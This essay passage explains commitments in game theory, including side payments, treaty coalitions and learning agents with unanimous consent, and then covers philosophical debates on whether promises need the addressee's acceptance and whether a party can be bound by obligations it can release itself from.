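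For example, suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 3. If Column cooperates and Row defects, Row gets 5 but pays 2.5, which leaves 2.5. If Column defects, Row gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that Row instead promises to return Column's 2.5 if Row cooperates, and to pay Column 1.1 if Column cooperates and Row defects. The refund cancels Column's offer, so Row again does better by defecting. Column can see this, so it cooperates and gets 1.1 rather than the 1 it would get by defecting. Row ends up with 3.9 and Column with 1.1.

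Column would be better off if it could refuse Row's promise. Column's own offer of 2.5 would still stand, so Row would cooperate to earn it, Column would defect, and each would get 2.5. Row therefore could not use this strategy if it needed Column's consent. Column objects to Row's payments changing Column's incentives, not to Row binding itself.

An addressee who cannot refuse a commitment may be able to respond with a commitment of their own. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, study a sender who commits to a policy for passing on information, such as a school that sets a grading policy. Suppose a third of the school's students are strong. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the school wants as many hired as possible. The school commits to recommending all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones.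 Slightly more than half of the recommended students are strong, so the employer hires them all but gains almost nothing.

The employer could bind itself first by announcing that it will ignore the school's recommendations unless the school recommends at most a quarter of the weak students. The school would accept this, because the employer would then hire half its students instead of none. Lin and colleagues conclude that the sender has two separate advantages, knowing more and making the first proposal. If the receiver can also commit itself, the sender no longer automatically makes the first proposal, and the two sides are in effect bargaining.

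### Ten players and a deal that needs them all

With only two players, a refusal usually ends the deal. With three or more, the others may go ahead without the player who refused, which can make refusing attractive.

Suppose each of ten players can pay 5 to give every player, including itself, a benefit of 2. A player who pays alone loses 3. If *k* players pay, each of them gets 2*k* − 5 and everyone else gets 2*k*. If all ten pay, each gets 15.

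Suppose players can join a coalition whose members pay whenever this leaves them better off than if none of them paid. Two members would each lose 1 by paying, so a coalition of two doesn't pay. Three members get 1 each, and the seven outsiders get 6 each. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would stop paying and everyone would get 0. No outsider wants to join, because a fourth member would get 3 and an outsider already gets 6. A coalition of ten is not stable, because a player who left would get 18 instead of 15. So the voluntary coalition has three members, and the total payoff is 45, compared with 150 if all ten paid.

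The economist Scott Barrett used this kind of test in a 1994 model of environmental treaties. He found that a self-enforcing treaty can attract many countries only when they would gain little from full cooperation. The same is true of the ten players. If each payment gave everyone 0.6 instead of 2, it would take nine members to make paying worthwhile, and a coalition of nine would be stable. But its members would get only 0.4 each, and if all ten paid, each would get 1.

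One solution is an *entry clause*, under which the deal takes effect only if all ten sign. Ten separate commitments would have the same effect if each player committed to pay on the condition that all the others made the same commitment. If a single refusal means nobody pays, each player compares 15 from signing with 0 from refusing, and signs.

But a player may expect that if it refuses, the other nine will make a new deal without it. They would then get 13 each, and the player who refused would get 18. A player does better by refusing if it expects at least eight others to go ahead anyway. The entry clause therefore works only if the players believe that no deal among eight or more of the others would follow a refusal.

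To see how reasonable that belief is, suppose that anyone who refuses is out for good, and that the remaining players can then try a new deal that all of them must sign. With three players left, all three sign, because a refusal would leave everyone with 0. With four left, one prefers to refuse, because signing brings 3 and leaving the other three to sign brings 6. With five left, one also refuses, because signing brings 5, which is less than 6. With six left, signing brings 7, so all six sign.

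By the same reasoning, deals among seven or eight players fail and a deal among nine succeeds. So when there are ten, each player would like to be the one who refuses and gets 18. A deal among nine is far better for the group than a coalition of three, but it gives the players a reason to race to be first to refuse. A player who could bind itself never to sign, and prove this to the others, would win the race. If two players did this at the same moment, only eight would be left, two of them would refuse in turn, and six would end up paying.

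Requiring everyone's consent protects each player from a deal it dislikes, but it also lets any player block a deal by withholding consent. The players can limit this power by lowering the threshold, say to nine signatures. Someone then has to be left out, and every player would prefer to be the one left out.

### Can players learn to use a right to refuse?

In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a unanimous-consent rule with software players that learn by trial and error. In each round, every player proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and accepts or rejects the whole set. If everyone accepts, the environment makes them carry out their proposals. If anyone rejects, they all choose freely. A player has to reveal only its proposed action for that round, whereas the program in Tennenholtz's game exposes its whole decision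 rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium under these rules, and so is mutual defection. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a learning method in which each player considers how its proposals affect the others' decisions to accept. In some versions they also penalised proposals that would leave any player worse off than having no deal. The players learned to propose and accept cooperation, but still defected when there was no deal. When they met a player who always proposed defection, they rejected the deal and defected too. Players who learned independently, without a way to commit, always ended up defecting, as did players who could offer each other payments under a contract.

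The researchers also tried two longer games. In one, two players start at opposite ends of a row of squares. Each step a player takes towards the other's end adds 1 to its own payoff and subtracts 2 from the other's. The players learned to stay at their own ends, which none of the rival methods achieved.

In the other game, certain combinations of different actions give one player 2 and take 1 from the other, and all other combinations give both players 0. No deal about a single round can benefit both players. When they could commit for several rounds at a time, they learned to take turns gaining 2, so each gained 1 over every two rounds. A right to refuse can therefore block a good arrangement if the players have to approve it one step at a time, because the player due to lose would always refuse.

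Zhu and colleagues then ran a public goods game with two, three, five and ten players, in which each player does best by letting the others contribute. With the penalty for one-sided proposals, more than 99% of the joint proposals won unanimous acceptance, even with ten players. The rules do not let the others go ahead without a player who refuses, which works like an entry clause that everybody believes, so the result does not contradict the worry about hold-outs. The penalty also steers the players towards deals that benefit everyone, so the experiment does not show that purely selfish learners would find such deals as easily.

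### Accepting a commitment and keeping it

In these experiments, the environment enforced every deal, but evolutionary models can allow players to break deals. Players in these models tend to copy strategies that earn more, so a strategy of accepting commitments and then breaking them can spread through the population if it earns more than the alternatives.

*Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) models firms that choose between a more and a less profitable technology. Two firms do best if they choose different technologies, but each would prefer the more profitable one. A firm can pay a fee to propose a deal. Some firms accept the deal and keep it, some never accept, and some accept but then do the opposite and must pay compensation.

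The firms want different things from the deal, so they have to settle who compensates whom. Suppose the better technology earns 5, the other earns 1, and the firm that will use the better one pays a fee of 1 to arrange the deal. That firm can then pay the other 1.5, which leaves both with 2.5. Ogbo and colleagues find that whether prior commitments help depends heavily on how the deal divides the gains and on how fierce the competition is. In larger groups, commitments are most useful when the market needs a good mix of both technologies.

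*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) finds that people may be happy to accept a commitment because it binds them to very little. In the paper's model, a commitment forms only if both players accept it, and each then pays a small cost. Afterwards each can still cooperate, defect or leave, since the commitment itself rules out none of these. If either leaves, both get more than they would from mutual defection but less than from mutual cooperation.

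The option to leave makes players slightly more willing to accept the commitment, but they hardly ever cooperate afterwards. If accepting reduces a player's payoff even slightly, cooperation falls almost to zero and players usually leave.

Song and Han then add an institution that rewards players who keep the commitment. If it rewards only those who cooperate, a moderate reward is enough to make cooperation common. If it also rewards those who leave without defecting, some players accept the commitment, leave and collect the reward. The stricter rule produces more cooperation. But when leaving is worth a lot and the rewards are small, the population earns more under the looser rule, because the stricter one discourages players from leaving when leaving would be better.

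## Does a promise bind before it is accepted?

In the games described so far, accepting a commitment mattered because it changed what the players did next. A promise, however, may create no obligation until it is accepted. Suppose Agnes tells Sam that she will collect him from the airport on Friday, and Sam hears her but is on the phone and doesn't answer. If she stays at home on Friday, has she broken a promise?

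Philosophers use the word *uptake* for what the addressee must do before a promise takes effect. Some think he only has to hear the promise. Others think he must also have a chance to refuse it, or must accept it, and on one view he helps to make it. According to *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake* (2023), philosophers have long debated uptake using invented cases, and their intuitions remain deadlocked. The reasons for each view therefore matter at least as much as its verdicts on those cases.

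### Hearing the promise

The German philosopher Adolf Reinach, writing in the early twentieth century, held that a promise has to reach the addressee but does not need his agreement. He thought that a promise by its nature gives the addressee a claim and the promisor an obligation, and that there was no point in looking for a deeper explanation. *Normative powers without conventions* defends the related idea, which many philosophers rely on, that a person makes a promise by communicating a suitable kind of intention.

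Reinach distinguished four things that "acceptance" could mean. Sam might agree inwardly, show his agreement without meaning to (by nodding, say), inform somebody that he agrees, or perform the act of accepting. The last two are easy to confuse. Sam can inform his sister, his boss and Agnes that he is happy with the promise as often as he likes, but he can accept it only once, and only by addressing Agnes.

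Inward agreement doesn't seem to make a promise binding. A private decision by Agnes would not give Sam a claim against her, so it is hard to see how a private thought of Sam's could. Telling his sister about the thought wouldn't change anything between him and Agnes either. But the act of accepting can make a promise binding. If Agnes says "I'll collect you, but only if you agree", she has no obligation until he agrees. Many promises carry this condition without anyone stating it, such as a promise to sell someone a house or to look after their children for three days.

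Followers of Reinach deny that all promises are like this. In one of their examples, Laura keeps skipping her runs. She wants a commitment she can't get out of on her own, so she promises her flatmate that she will go for a run at five. He carries on washing up. At five he needs her room for an online meeting, so he tells her to get going. He is entitled to insist, which he would not be if she had only told him her plans.

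Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, reach the opposite conclusion about a similar case. Alice tells Brandon, a stranger, that she would enjoy a drink by herself, and promises him she will be at the pub in time for it. They think that if Brandon doesn't care what she does that evening, the promise is deficient and she doesn't owe it to him to be there. On their account, a promise strengthens a reason the promisor already had to act for the addressee's sake, and Alice had no such reason.

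Laura's promise would pass this test if her flatmate cares about her running. The example gives good reason to think that an addressee can acquire a claim while staying silent, but it is less persuasive when the addressee is completely indifferent.

### Giving the addressee a say

The main argument for requiring more than that the addressee hear a promise is that the promise can give him something he does not want. The philosopher David Owens, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that promising exists because people often want authority over what others do. If you promise someone a lift home, he acquires the right to require you to drive him, and he may want this right for its own sake, apart from wanting to know how he will get home.

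The authority to release a promisor can also be unwelcome. Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, points out that someone who has it bears some responsibility for deciding when to use it, and that the promisor is acting partly on that person's behalf. Sam might be glad that a colleague gives up her weekends for a charity he supports, and still not want her to do it *for him*. Roth thinks a promise creates a special relationship between two people, and that both should have some control over whether they enter it.

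Some promises give the addressee authority that only the promisor should have. The philosopher Hallie Liberto imagines a friend who promises you that she will have a child. Liberto argues that you ought to reject this promise, because the decision should be your friend's alone. If a promise took effect as soon as you heard it, you would have authority over her decision before you could reject the promise.

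Reinach's followers reply that the addressee can protect himself by releasing the promisor. If Agnes promises to visit every Sunday and Sam says "please don't", she no longer has to come. This gives him nearly everything a right to refuse would, since either way he has to speak up and she is free afterwards. But if hearing the promise was enough to bind her, Agnes owed him the visits until he spoke, and he had to use an authority he never asked for to get rid of it. The difference would be larger if he could not reach her for a month, because she would stay bound all that time.

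The legal philosopher Charles Fried was uneasy about requiring acceptance when the addressee is obviously delighted, but he still thought the addressee must be able to refuse the promise itself, not only the benefit. Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, takes a similar position. She agrees that people have an interest in not becoming morally indebted to someone who makes them a promise, but thinks this interest is protected well enough if the addressee is entitled to turn down the promise or release the promisor, and can easily do so. She accepts that some promises are implicitly conditional on acceptance, but sees no reason to conclude that all of them are.

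Shiffrin is right to require that the addressee have an easy opportunity to refuse. If a man promises his girlfriend in front of both their families that he will move to her town, she can say no, but only by embarrassing everyone. Stephen Darwall, who compares promises to gifts, also requires more than the ability to say no. The addressee must be free to reject the promise, and nobody may force, manipulate or trick her into accepting it.

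### Does silence count?

Many writers have held that a promise must be accepted before it binds. In the ancient Roman procedure called *stipulatio*, the person who wanted the promise asked "Do you promise?" and the other answered "I promise", so the promise was clearly welcome. Thomas Hobbes described promising as transferring a right to someone who accepts it, and Hugo Grotius and Immanuel Kant also required acceptance. More recently, Judith Jarvis Thomson analysed giving one's word as asserting something and thereby inviting the addressee to rely on its truth. On her account, the addressee must receive and accept the invitation.

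The acceptance and non-rejection rules give different results only if Sam stays silent when Agnes makes him a promise. Roth gives three reasons for not treating silence as acceptance.

An addressee may be undecided and put off replying. If she makes up her mind a week later, Roth says, she can't assume the promise is in force and should ask whether the promisor is still willing. Some promises are inappropriate advances that don't deserve an answer, and Roth presumes that these create no obligation. He adds that someone might receive too many promises to keep track of which ones to reject.

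Shiffrin has a fair answer to two of these. A promise that needs a prompt reply may be one of those implicitly conditional on acceptance, and a person with hundreds of promises in her inbox has no easy way to reject them all. The unwelcome advance is harder for Shiffrin to answer. The addressee might need only a word to reject it, but she may reasonably feel that she shouldn't have to say anything to the person who made it.

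Acceptance also gives the promisor information. In another of Roth's examples, two old friends live far apart, and one, who has often cancelled his visits, now promises to come in May. The other is glad that it isn't April or June, when she is very busy, but she would most like him to come later in the summer, which doesn't suit him. She wants him to come in May only because he has promised to. He could spend a long time trying to work out from what he knows of her wishes whether she wants the visit enough for him to be under an obligation, but he doesn't have to if she accepts.

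Roth thinks an addressee can accept a promise without saying "I accept". If Sam asked Agnes for the lift, he has implicitly accepted her promise. Roth concedes that Shiffrin may be right about some promises, such as those a politician makes to an electorate, but he suspects that an unaccepted promise does not create an obligation *owed to* the addressees.

Requiring only that the addressee not reject the promise therefore seems to protect him well enough if he has heard it, can easily refuse, and knows how others will take his silence. If Sam said nothing because he was on the phone, Agnes can't tell whether he was content with the promise.

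### What does an addressee do when he accepts?

Sam does not accept Agnes's promise to come merely by believing that she will. An eavesdropper may believe it as firmly as Sam does, but he has not accepted anything and can't release her from the promise. Believing her and being spoken to are not enough either. A manager might tell a whole meeting that she is promising Justin to send out the reports by Friday. Everyone in the room may believe her, but she has promised only Justin.

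Roth proposes that Sam accepts the promise partly by intending that Agnes collect him and communicating this intention to her. Intending another person's action sounds odd, but Roth compares it to deciding in the morning to swim in the afternoon. The swimmer normally acts on that decision later without reopening the question. Agnes should treat Sam's acceptance in much the same way, because by promising she has invited him to settle whether she will go.

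Roth's account would explain several features of acceptance. It is irrational to intend, though not to want, two things that can't both happen. Accepting promises seems to be like intending in this respect. Suppose one colleague promises to have lunch with you, and another promises you a report by three o'clock, which he can finish only if the first skips lunch to help him. You can't reasonably accept both promises. Similarly, if someone can keep a promise only if you do something first, you should be prepared to do it or release him. The account also suggests why Sam has a special complaint if Agnes stays at home. She has gone against a decision she authorised him to make.

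Sharadin (2017), in *Two Problems for Accepting as Intending*, argues that acceptance and intention are too different to be the same thing. In his example, Cyril promises to make Salah breakfast, and Salah accepts. People who intend a result have some reason to do whatever makes it more likely. So if accepting the promise means intending that Cyril make breakfast, Salah has some reason to slice the bread. But Salah would surely protest that Cyril promised to do it. Sharadin agrees that Salah should say where the eggs are if Cyril can't cook without knowing, and objects only to the claim that Salah has a reason to take steps that would help but aren't necessary.

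Sharadin thinks Roth has overlooked one reason for accepting promises, which is to hand a task over to somebody else. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport, you can stop thinking about how to get there and start packing. If you instead intended that she drive you, you would have reason to put petrol in her car and send her reminders.

His second objection is that Roth's account would encourage people to make too many promises. If accepting a promise gives people a reason to help, Cyril should also promise Jack and Jess that he will make *Salah's* breakfast, in the hope that they will accept and then heat the oven. Salah would find this bizarre, and would expect a promise made to him to create a relationship between him and Cyril alone.

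Roth's partial answer to the first objection is that promisors often undertake, at least implicitly, to deal with everything that comes up. This may explain why Salah does not have to slice bread, but Sharadin claims that he has not even a weak reason to. The second objection is less convincing, because Jack and Jess would have little reason to accept a promise that brought them only work, and each would gain a right to insist on the breakfast. But neither objection shows that a promise can bind without acceptance. Salah might simply be accepting an invitation to rely on Cyril, as Thomson suggests.

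### A promise made by two people

Margaret Gilbert goes further and makes the addressee's agreement part of the act of promising. On her account, Agnes has promised Sam that she will collect him if three conditions hold. First, Agnes and Sam are jointly committed to endorse a plan as a body. Second, they created this commitment by each explicitly expressing readiness for it in conditions of *common knowledge*, which means roughly that everything is out in the open between them. Third, the plan specifies something for Agnes to do.

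For Gilbert, a joint commitment is a single commitment that belongs to two people together, rather than a separate commitment by each. If one person suggests a walk and the other says "sure, let's", they are jointly committed to going, and normally neither can cancel the commitment alone. Each owes it to the other to act accordingly. Gilbert uses this to explain why a promise always creates an obligation, and why that obligation is owed to the addressee. She thinks even immoral promises create this obligation, though other obligations may outweigh it.

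The addressee takes on an obligation too. If Laura promises to phone a friend, and he accepts but then takes his phone off the hook, Laura can rebuke him. Gilbert thinks this is because they are both party to the commitment. Reinach's followers reply that people should not obstruct one another's honest plans, so a bystander who overheard Laura's promise shouldn't cut the telephone wire either.

They also object that Gilbert is wrong about who makes a promise. Suppose a demon announces that it will kill the next person who makes a promise, and a man shouts "I promise never to forget you, Laura!" It would be strange for the demon to kill Laura as well. Someone can also plan to make a promise without wondering whether anyone will cooperate, but can't plan to make an agreement that way.

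Gilbert could reply that the man has only *offered* a promise, so the demon should kill nobody until Laura accepts. This is consistent, but people don't ordinarily talk that way. Another objection is that Gilbert's view makes addressees share the blame for wicked promises, but this seems weaker. If Sam tells Laura he promises to kill a cat for fun and she says nothing, she is not to blame, but on Gilbert's view he has not made a promise either. If she says "yes, do", she deserves some of the blame.

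A more technical difficulty concerns what the two parties commit themselves to. Agnes promised to drive to the airport, but if she and Sam are jointly committed to *endorsing a plan* in which she drives there, her obligation might seem to be to endorse the plan rather than to drive. Gilbert can say that they have already adopted the plan and Agnes only has to act on it. Gilbert's critics think this conflicts with the rest of her theory, in which a commitment gives people a reason to do something they have not yet done.

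### Four cases

These theories were mostly built around two adults in conversation, and they can be hard to apply to other addressees. Consider four cases.

Agnes promises to visit Sam every Sunday, and he immediately says he would rather she didn't. She also writes to him promising to keep her spare room free for him until June, and the letter is lying unopened in his hall. A father promises his newborn daughter that he will pay for her education. A carpenter promises the next head of the village school, who has not yet been chosen, that he will mend the roof.

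The table shows when the obligation begins if each view is applied in its simplest form.

| View | Unwelcome visits | Unopened letter | Newborn daughter | Next head of the school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reception** (Reinach) | At once, but Sam's reply ends it | When Sam reads it | When she can understand it | When the new head hears of it |
| **Non-rejection** (Shiffrin) | Never | When Sam has read it and had a chance to refuse | When she has had a chance to refuse | When the new head has had a chance to refuse |
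| **Acceptance** (Thomson, Owens) | Never | When Sam accepts | When she accepts, or someone accepts for her | When the new head accepts |
| **Joint commitment** (Gilbert) | Never | When Sam's agreement is common knowledge | When she is old enough to enter a joint commitment | When the new head's agreement is common knowledge |
| **Acceptance that reaches back** (Liberto) | Never | When Agnes made the promise, if Sam later accepts | When her father made the promise, if she later accepts | When the carpenter made the promise, if the new head later accepts |

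The first four views disagree about the unwelcome visits and about exactly when the other obligations begin. But on all four, Agnes, the father and the carpenter have no promissory obligation yet, unless someone accepts on the daughter's behalf. Requiring only that the promise be received, rather than accepted, doesn't change this, because these addressees have not received it.

Liberto describes promises that the addressee receives or accepts late, promises to people who can't yet act for themselves, and promises to someone whose identity is still open. She thinks the promisor can already be under an obligation in such cases. She argues that they are a problem for all the existing theories of uptake, and proposes that uptake has a "backward reach", meaning that the addressee can satisfy the uptake condition after the obligation has begun.

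This need not mean that Sam changes the past by opening a letter. Whether a wound is fatal depends on whether the patient later dies of it. In the same way, whether Agnes has an obligation in March might depend on whether Sam accepts in April. If he does, and she let the room to somebody else in March, she broke her promise to him.

On this view, the promisor may not know whether she has an obligation when she has to decide what to do. If Sam throws the letter away unopened, it seems to follow that Agnes never had one. She should presumably act as though he will accept, but then the mere possibility of acceptance guides her.

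*Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping* found that promisors feel less strongly bound if the addressee has not received the promise. This fits the view that reception matters, but these promisors may still feel partly bound, and their feelings can't show when the obligation begins.

Infants raise a further problem, because they can't form the attitudes that many theories of promising require. Nick Leonard argues that people owe it to small children, and to people with severe cognitive limitations, to keep promises made to them. Theories based on expectations can't explain this if the child expects nothing, and Gilbert's theory requires even more sophisticated thoughts. One answer, from the philosopher Albrecht, is that a parent who makes a promise to his child can also accept it on her behalf, as he might look after money that someone had given her. Albrecht allows promisors to do this only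 if they were already responsible for the addressee.

The father would then be both making the promise and accepting it, which raises the question of whether he could also release himself from it. His case is also an imperfect test, because most people think a father should provide for his daughter's education even if he never promised to. When they say he must keep his word, they may be responding to that duty.

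The carpenter has no such prior duty, so his case is a better test. If he sells his tools the day before the new head arrives, he doesn't yet know who she is, and she knows nothing about the roof. On Liberto's proposal, she can still say he wronged her if she would have accepted his promise, provided that she can accept a promise after he has made it impossible to keep. On the other views, he may have let down the village, but he did not break a promise to her.

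### What an unaccepted promise can still create

Agnes may have duties about the spare room even if her promise doesn't bind her until Sam accepts. Roth thinks people have a general obligation to take their promises seriously, which includes being ready to keep them if the addressee accepts. Agnes should therefore keep the room free for as long as it would reasonably take Sam to reply. Roth suspects she doesn't owe this to Sam in particular. If so, he and Liberto can agree that she shouldn't rent out the room in March but disagree about whether doing so would wrong Sam.

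Agnes also still has the reasons she had before she wrote the letter. If Sam has nowhere to live, she has a reason to keep the room for him whether or not he ever reads her letter. On Riedener and Schwind's account, a promise strengthens such reasons and shields them from some opposing reasons.

If Sam does read it and starts to count on the room, Agnes may acquire a stronger obligation even if he never accepts. T. M. Scanlon bases promissory obligations on a wider duty not to manipulate other people unfairly. His *Principle F* applies when Agnes deliberately leads Sam to expect that she will do something, knows that he wants to be assured of it, and has good reason to think that she has assured him. Both of them must also know her aims and his wish for assurance, but Sam doesn't have to say or do anything. Agnes must then do what she led him to expect, unless he consents to her not doing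 it or she has a special justification.

Thomson's account is closer to *reliance*, meaning that Sam plans around Agnes's promise as well as believing it. Scanlon argues that an obligation doesn't depend on reliance. In his example, Harold persuades a friend not to tell his new colleagues about an embarrassing incident. She is obliged to keep his secret even though Harold will do nothing differently whether or not she keeps quiet.

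Shiffrin changes the example to show that the addressee doesn't even have to expect the promisor to perform. Suppose Harold thinks his secret is so fascinating that his friend is bound to gossip, and tells her so. If she gossips, she has broken her promise, though she did what he expected. In another of Scanlon's cases, a man who has never repaid his debts borrows more money and sincerely promises to pay it back, but the lender doesn't believe he will. Scanlon says the man should repay out of gratitude. Shiffrin replies that the money was a loan, not a gift, and that if people with bad records couldn't make binding promises, they would have no way to show they had changed.

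The idea that all promissory obligations come from expectations is also circular, as Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace have argued. Sam expects Agnes to keep the room because she has an obligation to, but on Scanlon's account she has no obligation until he expects it. Roth replies that people who decide to take a walk normally believe, without needing evidence, that they will take it. If Sam accepts the promise by intending that Agnes keep the room, he can come to believe in the same way that she will. This reply depends on Roth's account of acceptance, so Sharadin's objections to that account threaten it too.

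These objections apply only to the claim that expectation is the source of *every* promissory obligation. Agnes can still plausibly acquire an obligation by knowingly leading someone to count on her. Suppose she repeats her offer to collect Sam from the airport, which she first made while he was on the phone. If he gives her a thumbs-up, he accepts by conduct. If he doesn't reply, but she sees him cancelling his taxi and knows why, she shouldn't leave him at the airport on the grounds that he never said yes.

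## Can a party be bound if it can release itself?

Once Sam has accepted Agnes's promise, only he can release her from it. But a man who vows to give up smoking can release himself without anyone else's agreement, and so can a parliament that passes a law to limit its own spending. Thomas Hobbes thought that such parties were not bound at all.

His example was the sovereign, meaning the ruler or assembly that makes a country's laws. In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign is not subject to its own laws, because it can repeal any law that troubles it, "and consequently he was free before". The argument has three premises:

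1. Whoever can bind a party can also release it.
2. If a party is bound only to itself, it is the one that does the binding, so it can release itself whenever it likes.
3. A party that can free itself whenever it likes is free already.

So a party bound only to itself is not bound.

Premise 1 is false of promises, because Agnes bound herself by promising and can't release herself. The argument needs to claim instead that the person to whom an obligation is *owed* can release the person who owes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* (2022) sets out Marcus Singer's 1959 version, in which a duty to someone gives that person a right, and whoever has a right can give it up. Singer concludes that since nobody can release himself from a duty, nobody has duties to himself.

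Hobbes and Singer were writing about obligations, but premise 3 is also plausible for strategic commitments. A driver who throws away his only steering wheel owes nothing to anyone, but he can't release himself from his commitment when he likes. If he has a spare wheel under the seat, he was never committed, because he can still steer.

### Promises to oneself

Suppose Laura had promised herself, rather than her flatmate, that she would run at five. Singer accepts Hobbes's conclusion and says she would only have been expressing her determination to run. The philosopher Anita Allen asks why we should assume that people who talk about duties to themselves don't mean it. But ordinary talk is weak evidence, since people also say they owe themselves a holiday.

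Some philosophers deny premise 1. Daniel Kading pointed out that a promise can still bind after the person who received it has died and can no longer release anyone. Followers of Kant say that your neighbours can't waive your duty to respect them, because you owe them respect because they matter, and they can't stop mattering at will. They say duties to oneself are of the same kind. This may explain why people owe themselves some self-respect, but it doesn't show that Laura is bound to run, since people do release each other from that sort of obligation.

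Paul Schofield in effect denies premise 2. He argues that a young smoker can owe it to her future self to stop, and her future self is not yet there to release her. Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, finds this too strict, because if our relation to our later selves is like our relation to other people, it might be wrong to have an operation that will hurt next month but spare us years of pain. He also doubts that the later self has a real power of release, because by the time she could use it, the smoking is over, and forgiving it then would not make it permissible.

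The most direct reply is to deny premise 3. The philosopher G. A. Cohen said that a law he makes for everyone, himself included, binds him until he repeals it. Connie Rosati defends promises to oneself in the same way in *The Importance of Self-Promises* (2011). Sam could release Agnes at any moment, but that doesn't make her free already. Rosati argues that Laura, likewise, is bound until she releases herself.

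But Agnes has to wait for Sam, and Laura doesn't have to wait for anyone. Schofield compares people in Laura's position to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Daniel Muñoz, who defends self-release in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), gives an example in which Agnes's position is more like Laura's. Suppose Sam is so easygoing that he is certain to release Agnes if she asks. She can more or less release herself, but if she doesn't ask and doesn't turn up at the airport, she has broken her promise.

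Muñoz concludes that Agnes's promise gives her a reason not to stay at home *without asking*, but no reason to make the trip. Schaab thinks it does give her a reason to make the trip, because the duty disappears only if she asks beforehand. Schaab seems right about Agnes, but Laura's case is harder because she can release herself without saying anything. Muñoz thinks people waive a duty to themselves by choosing to do what it forbids. If so, Laura can't break her promise by deciding to stay on the sofa, and it is hard to see what the promise was for.

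Defenders of promises to oneself therefore try to make release harder. Yuliya Kanygina argues that a person releases herself only through a decision she endorses on reflection. In her example, a diabetic who eats cake out of weakness has not released herself from her duty to look after her health, and her later guilt is appropriate. Schaab suggests that a man may owe it to himself *as a philosopher* to work on a paper. He can't release himself just because he would like to play a video game, since that wish has nothing to do with being a philosopher. Both would still allow release for good reasons. Someone who promised himself to save up for a laptop, for example, can stop saving if he gets a pay rise.

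Kyle Fruh accepts that releasing oneself may be easy but says it can still reveal a flaw in a person, such as a lack of "moral fiber". These accounts reasonably explain why Laura might feel ashamed on the sofa. They are less useful to anyone who wants to rely on her, because Laura also judges whether her reasons were good enough.

Dannenberg (2015) gives a different reason to resist Hobbes's conclusion, arguing in *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others* that sincerely promising something to another person in effect requires promising it to oneself. If that is right, anyone who thinks promises to oneself are impossible will also have trouble explaining how Laura could sincerely promise her flatmate anything.

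### Vows

The man who vowed after his father's funeral never to smoke again may be bound to someone besides himself. If Aquinas is right that a vow is a promise to God, the man's vow has an addressee, and Hobbes's argument does not apply to it. Aquinas held that a vow requires deliberation, a purpose and a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that saying the vow aloud before witnesses only confirms it.

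If Liberman is right that a vow has no addressee, nobody can release the man from his vow, and he wrongs nobody by smoking. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah found it very odd to say that a secret vow creates an obligation, since nobody has a corresponding right. Rosati answers that people who promise themselves something stake their authority over their own lives on it. The man has also staked his reputation if the other mourners heard him. But none of them can release him, and he can drop the vow if he is willing to think less of himself.

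### Two keys to one lock

Hobbes's conclusion concerns parties bound *only* to themselves, but premise 3 also applies to obligations to others. If it is true, nobody can owe another person anything while keeping the power to end the obligation. Molina (2023) argues in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* that people routinely owe each other things while keeping that power.

Molina pictures an obligation as a lock. The addressee holds the only key to a promise, but the person under the obligation holds one of the two keys to what Molina calls a *commitment*. Since "commitment" has a wider meaning elsewhere, "two-key commitment" is a clearer name.

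Molina's main example is a couple, Paula and John, who have agreed not to sleep with other people. While the agreement lasts, Paula owes it to John to keep it. He may demand that she keep it and blame her if she doesn't, and only he can forgive her. Molina thinks these marks of a directed obligation are all present. But Paula can end the obligation by telling John she is ending it, whether or not he agrees.

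Two-key commitments still need two people to make them. Molina holds that Paula is not bound until John takes up the claim she offers him, as many philosophers say of promises. The standard picture of promising also requires John's agreement to end the obligation, but Molina's account does not.

The account also avoids two problems about promises of sexual fidelity and marriage vows. Hallie Liberto thinks people shouldn't promise sexual fidelity, because nobody should have the authority over another adult's sex life that such a promise gives. Elizabeth Brake argues that marriage vows can't be promises, since it would then generally be wrong to divorce a spouse who wants to stay married. If Paula can release herself, John has no such authority over her, and neither problem arises.

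One might say that Paula has made an ordinary promise, and that John has an overwhelming reason to release her once she wants to end the relationship. Molina replies that people who break up don't give their partner a reason to release them and then wait for the partner to act on it. Another suggestion is that Paula promised to be faithful only for as long as she and John were together. Molina thinks this restates his own view, because Paula can end the relationship by saying so.

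His other example is a political party. People who join take on a duty not to plot with its opponents, which they can end by resigning. They may also owe a membership fee, which only the party's board can waive. So a person can release herself from some of her duties to an organisation but not from others.

Releasing oneself from an obligation can still be wrong. Suppose a member resigns during an election campaign to join the other side. Her former colleagues may resent it and demand an explanation. Molina says they can no longer demand her loyalty or blame her for breaking an obligation, because she ended it first. Their complaint is that she gave too little weight to their interests when she decided to leave.

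### What is left if you only have to give notice?

Bernard Williams wrote that once he is under an obligation, "there is no escaping it". Molina answers that this depends on what the obligation is for. A duty not to injure people would be pointless if you could cancel it before hitting someone, but a duty of fidelity is valuable partly because the person under it could leave but doesn't.

That explains why people might want such obligations, but it doesn't show that they constrain anyone. Molina's answer is that Paula remains bound until she has told John she has changed her mind. He calls this a "minimal constraint".

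To release herself, Paula has to do something that John will notice. This requirement may be minimal, but it rules out what John is most likely to worry about. Paula can't sleep with someone on Friday and tell John on Saturday that she had already ended the agreement in her own mind. Laura's case is different because her decision, on her sofa, not to run may itself be a release.

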